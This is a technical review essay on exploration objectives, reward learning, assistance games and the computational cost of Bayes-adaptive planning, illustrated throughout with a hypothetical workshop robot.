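One novelty reward gives $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an observation the agent has already seen $N$ times. The machine has four possible observations, and after inspection the agent sees the same one almost every time. Over 100 steps, an agent that inspects can earn at most about 20.4. An agent that plays can earn about 30, by seeing that observation about 50 times and two others about 25 times each. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this reward over 64 or more steps skips inspection. Over an unlimited future, every policy has an infinite total reward and an average of zero per step, so neither measure distinguishes between them.

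Rewarding surprise has the same result for every discount factor below 1. The reward is again $-\log_2 p$, but $p$ now comes from an exact Bayesian forecast, so a poor model is not the problem. Each active display step gives a reward of 1 bit for the random colour, while a dark display gives none. The alarm steps also favour play. On the first, an agent that skipped inspection assigns a ring probability 1/4, so its expected surprise is 0.81 bits. Inspecting beforehand lowers this to 0.5 bits, because half the time the agent already knows that the alarm will never ring.

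Viteri and colleagues measure empowerment as the information a sequence of button presses carries into the last observation. This is 1 bit if that observation comes from an active display and zero otherwise. Half the steps are display steps, so the long-run average is $(1-s)/2$ bits per step. The error happens to have the same formula, so the policies with the most empowerment have the largest error. These policies also skip inspection at every discount factor below 1 and for every fixed sequence length.

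A defender of empowerment could object that the agent has kept a useful ability, because if its owner later wants a particular digit on the display, only an agent that chose to play can show it. The criterion compares evidence and ignores any abilities the agent gave up to get it, so a robot that destroyed a drawer to find out how it worked could be a perfect explorer. Viteri and colleagues' result shows that empowerment can miss evidence, but it doesn't show that empowerment always prepares an agent badly.

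Three other objectives depend on the states an agent visits, so Viteri and colleagues tested each in its own small world. In each world, only one action reveals an unknown bit. They scored each policy by the worse of its results for the bit's two values.

The first objective rewards spreading visits evenly over states. In its world, one action leads to a state that shows the bit, and another leads to one of two states at random. The random action spreads visits more evenly, so every maximising policy chooses it and has an error of 1/2. The second objective, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards varied actions and unpredictable results. Reading the bit has one possible result and the alternative has two. The best policy makes all three equally likely, so it reads the bit a third of the time and has an error of 1/3.

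The third objective rewards skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they reach. If both of an agent's two skills read the bit, they would lead to the same state, so at most one can read it. The agent therefore reads the bit at most half the time, and its error is between 1/4 and 1/2. These errors can't be used to rank the objectives, because the worlds are different. The results also describe policies that maximise each objective exactly. An agent that learned over many runs might inspect in some of them, even if its final policy did not.

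### Evidence in instalments

Rewarding changes in belief seems safer, because a random colour does not change what the agent believes about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues tested four such rewards, and all four favour inspection at every discount factor below 1. But two of them fail in another world, where the agent must learn four independent bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals three, one after another, and never the fourth. The table shows each reward's expected undiscounted total.

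| Reward for a change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared change in square roots of probabilities (Hellinger) | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The absolute change from one observation cannot exceed 2, however much the agent learns from it. Learning one bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 changes the probabilities by 1 in total, so three such steps earn 3. The Hellinger reward has a similar problem. At discount factors of 0.9 or more, both rewards give a higher return to the agent that never learns the fourth bit and so has an error of 1/2.

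Information gain avoids this because its expected values add up to the total fall in uncertainty. The agent starts with 4 bits of uncertainty and ends with either 0 or 1, whatever happens in between. Viteri and colleagues prove that a policy that explores strictly better than another has higher total information gain, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and each has a positive prior probability. The same is true of the Brier reward.

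Suppose one agent's records can be converted into another's. The first agent must have gained at least as much information, because processing a record cannot add information about the world. If the two agents gained the same amount, the conversion loses none of that information, and Bayes' rule gives a way to reverse it with no error on average. The error in any one world is at most the average error divided by that world's prior probability. For example, if the least likely world has a probability of 0.01, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.1 in any world. As the average error goes to zero, so does the error in every world. Each agent's records can then be converted into the other's, so neither agent explores strictly better.

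This argument fails for the alarm machine because it has infinitely many possible worlds, and their prior probabilities have no lower limit above zero. Every policy eventually gains 2 bits, whether or not it inspects. Any discount factor below 1 breaks the tie in favour of inspection, but in other problems discounting can make an agent choose less information sooner over more information later. At a discount factor of 0.5, an agent would choose one bit now over all four bits three steps later, which would count as only half a bit.

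Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement, even with infinitely many worlds. It is a weighted sum of imitation errors over a list of records that an agent might want to imitate. But they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy, because doing so would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop.

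The researchers tried finite versions of this score in 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds. They gave the agents the exact probabilities in each world and computed the best policies for three steps, so the agents did not have to learn. They then measured how well the hardest of 32,768 four-step policies could be imitated using each policy's records. Minimising the average imitation error did better than the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two.

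The advantage depended on the comparison. Viteri and colleagues gave both methods longer to collect evidence and counted the sets in which each could imitate six fixed reference policies with an error of at most 0.02. With four steps, the Brier reward succeeded in six sets and the average-error score in four. With five steps, the Brier reward succeeded in 10 and the average-error score in 14, compared with eight for information gain, five for the novelty reward and four for random actions. An earlier test on 10 sets, which used a different imitation score, found no wins over the Brier reward. The researchers designed the larger study after looking at the cases, and they do not claim that their score is better in general.

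### Predicted information gain and later tasks

The alarm results concern what evidence could be useful for. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, tested whether agents that learned faster were actually better at tasks they received later. Their agents tried to learn the effects of every action in every state. To choose an action, an agent calculated its *predicted information gain*, which is how much the agent expects its forecast to improve if it takes the action once:

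$$\text{PIG}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s')\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{p}_{s'} \,\|\, \hat{p}\,\big)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the agent's current forecast of the next state, and $\hat{p}_{s'}$ is what the forecast would become if the next state were $s'$. The agent computes how far each possible next state would shift the forecast, then averages these shifts.

If the workshop robot has never pressed a drawer button and starts with a uniform prior, one press would move its estimated chance of success from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, a predicted gain of 0.082 bits. After eight successes in ten presses, the predicted gain from another press is only 0.004 bits, so the robot would do better to try something else. The noisy television also stops being attractive, because each press changes the robot's forecast less than the one before, even though the next channel remains just as hard to guess.

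Little and Sommer compared several ways of exploring in three kinds of world, using 200 examples of each kind. In worlds with completely random connections, random actions worked almost as well as jumping to any state at will. Mazes of 36 rooms were harder, because many of their walls contained transporters that sent the agent to a room where it got stuck. In these mazes, choosing the action with the highest immediate predicted gain was no better than acting at random. Agents learned much faster when they planned about ten steps ahead to reach places where they expected to learn more.

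The researchers interrupted the agents at various points and gave them two kinds of task: finding the quickest way to a given state, and collecting as much reward as possible in 100 steps after being told a randomly chosen reward for every state. Agents that planned ahead for predicted information gain were among the best at both tasks in all three kinds of world, and no other realistic strategy achieved this. They also did better than a reward-driven agent that had explored by setting itself destinations, even though one of the tasks was navigation.

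This is direct evidence that exploring without a task can prepare an agent for one. It applies most clearly to agents with accurate priors, since Little and Sommer gave their agents priors that matched how the worlds were generated. Their reported rankings of the strategies don't show how much reward the better explorers gained.

### Knowing more than any task needs

Little and Sommer chose destinations and rewards at random from the whole world, so knowledge of one part was as likely to be useful as knowledge of another. But most jobs an owner gives a workshop robot involve only a few parts of the workshop. A robot that maximises information gain will study twenty drawers equally, even if every likely job uses the same one.

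Theorists have worked out how much exploration this extra knowledge requires. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores without reward for a number of episodes, then has to find a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives. The paper's method succeeds for every possible reward function. It can neglect states that no policy is likely to reach, because these hardly affect the expected return. Since each episode starts afresh, the agent can also try different startup choices in different episodes, which the alarm machine does not allow.

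Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that, when the effects of actions can change from step to step, any such method needs a number of episodes on the order of

$$\frac{|S|^2\,|A|\,H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $\epsilon$ the loss of return that the designer will accept. Earlier methods already achieve this, apart from logarithmic factors. If the reward will come from a limited list that the designer fixes in advance, $|S|^2$ becomes $|S|$ when $\epsilon$ is small. In a workshop with 1,000 states, preparing for every conceivable job would therefore take roughly 1,000 times as many episodes as preparing for a list of jobs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The list can be long, as long as its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the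 numbers of states, actions and steps.

The saving is possible because an agent with a known reward only needs to estimate how good the next state will be on average, and many errors in the separate next-state probabilities cancel out in that average. An agent that must be ready for any reward cannot rely on this cancellation, because some reward function will depend on exactly the probabilities it got wrong.

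The same problem affects the choice between inspection and play. If no later task will depend on whether the alarm rings, inspection has no value of information, and an agent that inspects loses a working display for nothing. Little and Sommer suggest giving some information more weight than the rest. The right weights would depend on which tasks are likely, but their agents' exploration gathered no evidence about that.

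## What counts as evidence about the objective?

The workshop robot can learn from trials what its actions do, but it can learn which results are worth having only if something it can observe depends on the objective, and often nothing does. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) consider goals that a designer defines over their own observations, which can include things the agent never sees. For example, the owner might judge each tray by whether its bolts fit a machine in another building. If the owner never reports back, the robot could fill trays for a year without finding out whether the bolts fit.

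### Two hypotheses that no trial can separate

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an extreme case. An agent has two hypotheses about its world and sees the same thing whatever it does. It should always take the first action under one hypothesis and always take the second under the other. Nothing irreversible can happen, so the agent can try both actions as often as it likes. But each observation has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the agent's beliefs never change.

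Suppose the workshop has two identical chutes. One leads to the owner, who values each tray at 1, and the other leads to a scrap heap, where a tray is worth nothing. The robot thinks each chute is equally likely to lead to the owner. Nothing comes back up either chute.

The robot can still maximise expected reward. Kosoy defines the *perceived effective reward* as the average of the true reward, given the agent's history $h$ of actions and observations:

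$$\bar{R}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s) \mid h\right]$$

Here $s$ is the true state, which the agent might not observe. Replacing $R$ with $\bar{R}$ leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, because the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. In the workshop, $\bar{R}$ is 0.5 per tray for either chute, so the robot may as well use whichever is closer.

The replacement does change the agent's *regret*, the gap between its expected return and that of a reference agent that knew the true environment from the start. With the true reward, the reference agent sends every tray to the owner and earns 1 per tray. The robot averages 0.5, so its regret is 0.5 per tray. With the perceived reward, the reference agent knows how everything observable behaves, but it is still scored as if the right chute were unknown. It also gets 0.5 per tray, so the robot's regret is zero. A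 designer who looked only at the perceived reward would conclude that the robot had nothing left to learn, even if every tray went to the scrap heap.

Kosoy restricts the theory to rewards that depend on something an experiment could detect. Every such reward has an experiment whose result is an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. In one example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it needs to weigh a ball before it can tell good sorting from bad. In another example, an agent shapes scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening the shutter shows the agent what it has made but ruins the piece, so the agent should look occasionally while it practises and keep the shutter closed afterwards.

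This restriction rules out some reasonable goals. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet with its own body, after which it cannot check whether the person survived. If every outcome after the robot's destruction looks the same to it, those outcomes must all have the same reward under Kosoy's definition.

### Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes

Many rewards are visible only some of the time. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which a *monitor*, such as a supervisor or a sensor, shows some rewards and hides others. Hidden rewards still count towards the return. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), pressing a button makes rewards visible but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to go to the rewarding cell without pressing the button, but the agent must first press it to learn which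 policy is best.

Some rewards may never be visible. In one of Kazemipour and colleagues' examples, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but it can never observe the result of going left. They consider all the versions of the problem that the agent cannot tell apart and choose the policy that does best in the worst one. This agent takes the gold bars, even if the treasure is on the left.

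A Bayesian agent would use its prior instead of the worst-case rule. In one of the test worlds, the snake is worth −10, the gold bars 0.1 and the treasure 1, so a Bayesian agent would go left if it considered the treasure more than about 92% likely. An agent following the worst-case rule needs no such probability, but it would turn down a treasure that was 99.9% likely.

The algorithm spends some episodes looking for rewards it has not yet seen. In the others, it maximises return while assuming that any reward still unseen has the lowest possible value. It beat the previous best algorithm in 43 of 48 test problems and matched it in the other five. In one test, the monitor, when on, showed rewards only 5% of the time. The algorithm still found the policy with the best worst-case return, but much more slowly.

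### Uncertainty alone does not make an agent careful

The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* points out that an agent unsure of its objective will not necessarily act cautiously, although people often expect it to. If the agent expects no further evidence about its objective, it maximises the probability-weighted average of the objectives it considers possible.

Suppose the robot finds a box of old parts. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the owner wants the box gone, in which case throwing it away is worth 1. Otherwise the owner needs the parts, and throwing them away is worth −5. Leaving the box alone is worth 0. If the owner will never comment, throwing the box away is worth $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$ on average, so the robot throws it away. If the owner will be back in the morning to say what the box is for, waiting is worth almost 0.9, because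 the robot will then throw the box away only if the owner wants it gone. The robot is equally uncertain in both cases, but it has a reason to wait only when it expects the owner to tell it more.

The post concludes that expected information gain about the objective is a better guide to caution than uncertainty is. But the information must be relevant to the decision. A robot that expected to learn only whether its owner prefers trays on the left or the right would still throw out the box tonight.

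One commenter on the post noted that an agent's expected information gain shrinks towards zero as it learns. Any caution based on that gain is therefore temporary, and the agent needs a fairly good idea of the true objective by the time it stops learning. Another replied that the agent doesn't need to know the best policy exactly, since a household robot can be useful without the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

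### Reading a stated reward in its setting

An owner can provide evidence by writing a reward function, but people make mistakes when writing one. Singh and colleagues looked for the reward that a designer should give to a limited learner. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the opposite problem of inferring the reward a fallible designer meant from the one the designer wrote.

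They assume that designers test a reward in some training world $\tilde{M}$ and tend to choose one that produces good behaviour there. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells a robot crosses. If the intended weights are $w^*$, the probability that the designer writes the weights $\tilde{w}$ is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}(\tilde{w})\right)$$

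The vector $\tilde{\phi}(\tilde{w})$ contains the average feature totals when a robot pursues $\tilde{w}$ in the training world. Its product with $w^*$ is how good that behaviour really is. The number $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. At $\beta = 0$ the designer writes rewards at random, and the stated reward is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}(\tilde{w})\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}(v)\right)}\; P(w^*)$$

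where the sum covers every reward $v$ that the designer could have written. Without this division, the posterior would favour intended rewards under which any behaviour at all scores well.

In one example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training world is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and she writes a reward that works well there. The robot then enters a world that is 5% lava, which Alice never thought about. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through the lava, because the reward doesn't penalise it.

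Alice's silence about lava has a different effect under the formula. The training world has no lava, so the lava total in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever reward she writes. The intended weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and the denominator. If the weights are independent under the prior, seeing Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

Uncertainty about the lava weight is still not enough to make the robot avoid lava. Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and a detour around one lava cell costs 2 points. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning with the average discards the uncertainty. They instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. Here that is the detour, which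 scores −2, whereas driving through the lava could score −10. The robot's caution comes from this rule, which they add to the Bayesian inference.

With explicit labels for each terrain, their robot reliably avoided the lava. It also avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings, with no label marking lava as a separate terrain. It did worse when a classifier had first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The inference then had to account for behaviour planned on those labels, which are not a weighted sum of the sensor readings, and also estimate how uncertain the reward was.

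Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer follow-up questions to work better.

### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Owners can also show a robot what they want, or compare examples of its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions would remain possible even with unlimited data of each kind. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, so a robot that only needs that policy can ignore the difference.

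Other ambiguity does harm when the workshop changes. Suppose an owner demonstrates the drawer button, which opens the drawer 90% of the time and jams it the other 10%. The owner chooses better actions more often than worse ones. These choices reveal at most the average reward for a press, say 0.8. The table shows three pairs of rewards for opening and jamming that give this average, and what each pair implies about a new workshop where the button jams half the time.

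| Reward if the drawer opens | Reward if it jams | Average in the old workshop | Average in the new workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 4 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that perfectly explains the demonstrations in one environment can take any average value in another, for every action whose effects differ between the two. The result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome. A designer who knows that a jammed drawer is never worth more than an open one could rule out some of these rewards in advance.

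By comparing a short recording of an open drawer with one of a jam, the owner can help the robot learn about the two outcomes separately. The robot learns more if the owner sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the owner prefers a full tray to a half-full one, and a half-full tray to an empty one. If the owner is perfectly consistent, the robot learns only this order, which isn't enough for it to decide whether to accept a half-full tray or take a 50% chance of a full one and otherwise get an empty one.

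Now suppose the owner makes more mistakes when two options are closer in value, and chooses an option that is better by $d$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If the owner chooses the full tray over the half-full one 73% of the time, and the half-full tray over the empty one 88% of the time, the differences in value are 1 and 2. If the empty tray is worth 0, the half-full tray is worth 2 and the full tray is worth 3. The gamble is worth 1.5, so the robot should accept the half-full tray. This conclusion requires many repeated comparisons and an owner whose mistakes follow the formula.

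### Learning a goal while helping with it

An assistant can also learn a human's goal by working alongside them. In this setup, called an *assistance game*, the two share a reward, but at first only the human knows what it is. Until recently, most experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a world based on *Minecraft*, but the assistant cannot see the person's plan. The world has 1,100 locations, and each can hold one of ten block types, including air. Both players earn 1 for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

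An assistant trained with PPO barely helped. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' method separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network takes everything that has happened so far as input and predicts the person's next action and the goal. It estimates the probability of each block type at each location, which takes only 11,000 numbers, instead of storing a probability for each house. During training, the assistant plans with these predictions using a tree search over possible actions.

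With a simulated human, this assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, this assistant often removed the rest, so it was treating corrections as evidence about the plan.

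These are strong results for an agent that updates its belief over objectives as it works. But Laidlaw and colleagues drew the training and test houses from the same collection, so the true goal was always of a kind the assistant had learned to expect.

An assistant that infers a person's goal by watching them must also decide when to act. *MindZero* (2026) notes that inferring the goal too late can leave little chance to help, while committing too early to the wrong goal can incur large penalties. Sometimes it is better to ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to suggest what a user might mean. Their assistant simulates the user's possible answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the penalty for asking.

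For the box of old parts, an answer would raise the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.9, so the robot should ask if the question itself reduces the reward by less than 0.5. Now suppose the owner would notice a mistake and retrieve the box, which would reduce the reward by 1. Throwing the box away without asking then has an expected reward of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the robot should ask only if the question reduces the reward by less than 0.1.

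In tests on household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, when users could easily correct answers, the assistant often estimated that asking had no advantage over acting. A rule that maximised information gain could not be used to make this comparison, because it ignores both the downside of asking and whether the answer matters to the task.

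A person's actions cannot always reveal their whole goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated rounds in which the person's preference may change each time and the assistant sees one action before responding. A person with three possible actions can signal at most three different preferences per round, and the most informative action may not be the most useful one. With the paper's algorithms, the person and assistant learn to get, in the long run, at least about 63% ($1-1/e$) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would get.

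### When the true objective is missing from the prior

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by a likelihood, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the robot sees. If the true objective starts at zero, the robot may still become very confident in whichever wrong candidate best fits the evidence.

Suppose the robot still believes that its job is either sorting bolts or clearing the bench. A sorted tray would earn a payment with probability 0.8 if the job were sorting and 0.3 if it were clearing the bench. But the owner wants something else, and pays for 60 of the first 100 trays. By Bayes' rule, sorting is now over 6,000 times as likely as clearing the bench, so the robot is almost certain of the wrong job.

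Checking the model's fit would reveal the problem. If the job were sorting, the robot should have received about 80 payments, with a standard deviation of 4, so the 60 it received is five standard deviations too low. The robot can run this check without knowing the right answer, but the check wouldn't identify the actual job.

A broader prior can also create this doubt. Suppose the robot had assigned 1% of its initial probability to "some other job", under which every payment probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After the same 100 trays, that 1% would have grown to about 99%. The robot still wouldn't know what to do, but it would have a good reason to ask.

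Recent methods also add candidate goals as they run. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use a language model to propose new goals as a conversation continues and drop unlikely ones. A shopper might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then rule out dairy. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) similarly lets a robot infer goals such as opening an oven, whereas earlier methods often allowed only fixed locations or behaviours the robot had already seen. Neither method guarantees that the true goal will be among the candidates, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that theirs finds the best policy or settles on the right goal.

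The likelihoods can also be wrong. One commenter on the post about utility uncertainty objected that the probability of an observation under a given objective is an arbitrary choice, not a fact about the world. This objection is too strong for a payment whose rules the robot knows, but it is a serious problem for human behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the evidence a person's action provides depends on the person's whole policy. Picking up a large bolt may be strong evidence for sorting by size if the owner is choosing bolts to show the robot what to do, but it is no evidence if the owner always picks up the nearest bolt.

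*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that most methods assume people choose almost optimally, with some random mistakes. People also discount the future inconsistently and are sensitive to risk. The paper cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

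Designers can test such models against real behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders. The two that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. Models that only imitated recorded actions predicted well but built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted well, built at a realistic pace, and generally produced the best assistants.

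A good fit to behaviour doesn't guarantee the right objective. Skalse and Abate describe a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about inferring both a person's reward and how they choose actions from behaviour alone. Some explanations that fit the behaviour get the reward badly wrong, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. For example, a robot might watch its owner sort bolts every day. The owner might want the bolts sorted and be good at getting what they want, or want them mixed and reliably do the opposite. Both explanations predict the same actions, so the robot can reject the second only if its designer made that explanation unlikely from the start.

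## What does it cost to plan with these beliefs?

A robot may still be unable to compute what to do even if its prior includes the right job and its owner reliably rewards good work. It has to store and update its probabilities, work out which action is best given everything it might learn later, and carry out enough trials to learn anything. Finding the Bayes-optimal action can be impractical even in a world with five states, although updating a belief can take a single addition.

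### Updating the belief

With a Dirichlet prior, an agent in a workshop with 1,000 states and ten actions needs ten million counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A phone can easily store these. Kolter and Ng (2009) note in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that each step only adds 1 to one of the counts. Updating the probabilities of a short list of candidate jobs is also quick.

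Planning takes more computation when beliefs link many unknowns. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* tested an agent on an infinite grid where each row and column has its own unknown parameter. The chance that a cell contains a reward is the product of its row's parameter and its column's. A reward could be due to a good row or a good column, so no simple set of counts describes the posterior. The agent approximated it by repeatedly proposing new parameter values and accepting or rejecting them based on how well they fit the rewards seen so far.

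### How quickly the possible beliefs multiply

Planning is harder because the robot has to consider every belief it might hold later. Suppose it can pull either of two levers, and each pull wins or loses. Four counts summarise its experience, the wins and losses on each lever. After $t$ pulls, the number of possible records is

$$\binom{t+3}{3}$$

The number of possible records is 286 after 10 pulls, 23,426 after 50 and 176,851 after 100. Keeping only counts greatly reduces the number of cases, since 10 pulls have over a million possible ordered histories ($4^{10}$). The robot can find the best policy for 100 pulls by working backwards from the last pull through all the records, about 4.6 million in total. An ordinary computer can do this quickly.

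Adding a few states makes this approach impractical. With five states and two actions, there are $5 \times 2 \times 5 = 50$ counts. Twenty steps can be divided among 50 counts in

$$\binom{69}{20} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{17}$$

ways. The true number of records is smaller, because each transition has to start in the state where the previous one ended. But a computer that processed a billion records per second would need almost four years to get through that many. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes Duff's formulation of the problem in these terms, as an MDP with exponentially more states than the original one.

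### An exception for independent levers

A *bandit* is a problem with one state and several levers whose rewards are unknown. With ten win-or-lose levers, there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ possible records after 100 pulls, but the agent doesn't need to consider them all. It can give each lever a number based only on that lever's wins and losses, then pull the lever with the highest number. This number, the *Gittins index*, is the guaranteed reward per pull that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the lever with the option of switching to the guaranteed reward later. If all the levers have the same prior, one table with 5,151 entries covers every possible record of up to 100 pulls of a lever.

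The index includes the value of learning. Suppose a lever has counts of 17 wins and 19 losses, including the prior, and the discount factor is 0.95. Its estimated chance of paying 1 is 17/36, or 0.472, but *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* gives its index as 0.5044. The agent should therefore choose it over a lever that always pays 0.5. The uncertain lever might turn out to be better, and the agent can switch if it doesn't.

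This shortcut requires that pulling one lever changes nothing about the others. The workshop robot doesn't meet this condition because its actions move it around, which changes what it can do next. Its beliefs about the rewards for different tasks are also linked through its candidate jobs, so a reward for sorted bolts lowers the reward it expects from clearing the bench. Kolter and Ng describe the bandit as an exception and note that the Gittins approach does not extend to MDPs with several states.

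### What the hardness results cover

*Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a Bayes-adaptive MDP becomes a *partially observable* MDP if the unknown action effects are treated as a hidden part of the state. *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) cites two results on how hard partially observable problems are to solve. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that the problem is undecidable over an unlimited future, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

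A hard class of problems can contain easy members, such as the bandit, so these results don't prove that every Bayes-adaptive problem is hard. *On Planning while Learning* studies a case closer to the robot's, in which an agent knows several ways its environment might behave but not which is the real one. Finding a satisfactory plan is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE) when the description of the environment is general enough, and the plan can be exponentially large.

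Discounting makes undecidability matter less in practice. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything after step 200 contributes at most 0.004% of the largest possible return. An agent that accepts this loss can stop planning there, which leaves a finite problem. But it could still reach far too many beliefs within 200 steps to search them all, so every practical method is approximate.

### Planning on the average world

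The simplest approximation replaces each uncertain probability with its current average and solves the result as an ordinary MDP. After each action, the robot updates its counts and solves the new average MDP. For the workshop with 1,000 states and ten actions, one pass over the transition table takes about ten million multiplications, and 200 passes are enough at a discount factor of 0.95. That is a lot of arithmetic, but it doesn't grow exponentially with how far ahead the robot plans.

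The method gives up the value of learning, because the robot plans as if its belief would never change. It would choose the guaranteed 0.5 over the lever with an average of 0.472 every time. Kolter and Ng compensate with a bonus for actions that the robot has rarely tried:

$$\frac{\beta}{1 + n(s,a)}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the total count for action $a$ in state $s$, including counts from the prior, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus has this form because a single new outcome changes the predicted probabilities by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total. This limits the extra return from learning over $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and a bonus with $\beta = 2H^2$ is always large enough to cover it.

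Kolter and Ng prove that, with high probability, this robot does almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring a constant and a logarithm, the limit is $|S||A|H^6/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss. They tested it on a chain of five states, where the best policy keeps moving towards a large reward at the far end, even though going back gives a small immediate reward. Each action has the opposite effect 20% of the time. With $H = 6$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 47 million steps and the proof requires $\beta = 72$, but $\beta = 2.5$ worked much better in practice.

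The robot may also settle permanently on the wrong policy. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and another always gives slightly less than 0.75. After 10,000 pulls of the first lever, the robot's estimate of its average reward will typically be off by about 0.004, while the bonus at $\beta = 2.5$ is only 0.00025. A run of bad luck can make the first lever look worse than the second, and the bonus is too small to make the robot try it again. Kolter and Ng show that, for a suitable gap between the two levers, this happens with probability greater than 0.15. The Bayes-optimal policy has the same weakness, so their approximation doesn't introduce it.

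### A bonus that uses the whole belief

Counts ignore what one observation reveals about other actions. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, instead base the bonus on how widely the possible worlds disagree:

$$\beta_R\, \sigma_R(s,a) + \beta_P \sqrt{\sum_{s'} \sigma_P^2(s' \mid s,a)}$$

The first term is the standard deviation of the action's reward across the worlds the robot considers possible. The second is the same measure for the probabilities of the next states. Both measure what the robot doesn't know, so the bonus shrinks with experience even if the action's results remain random.

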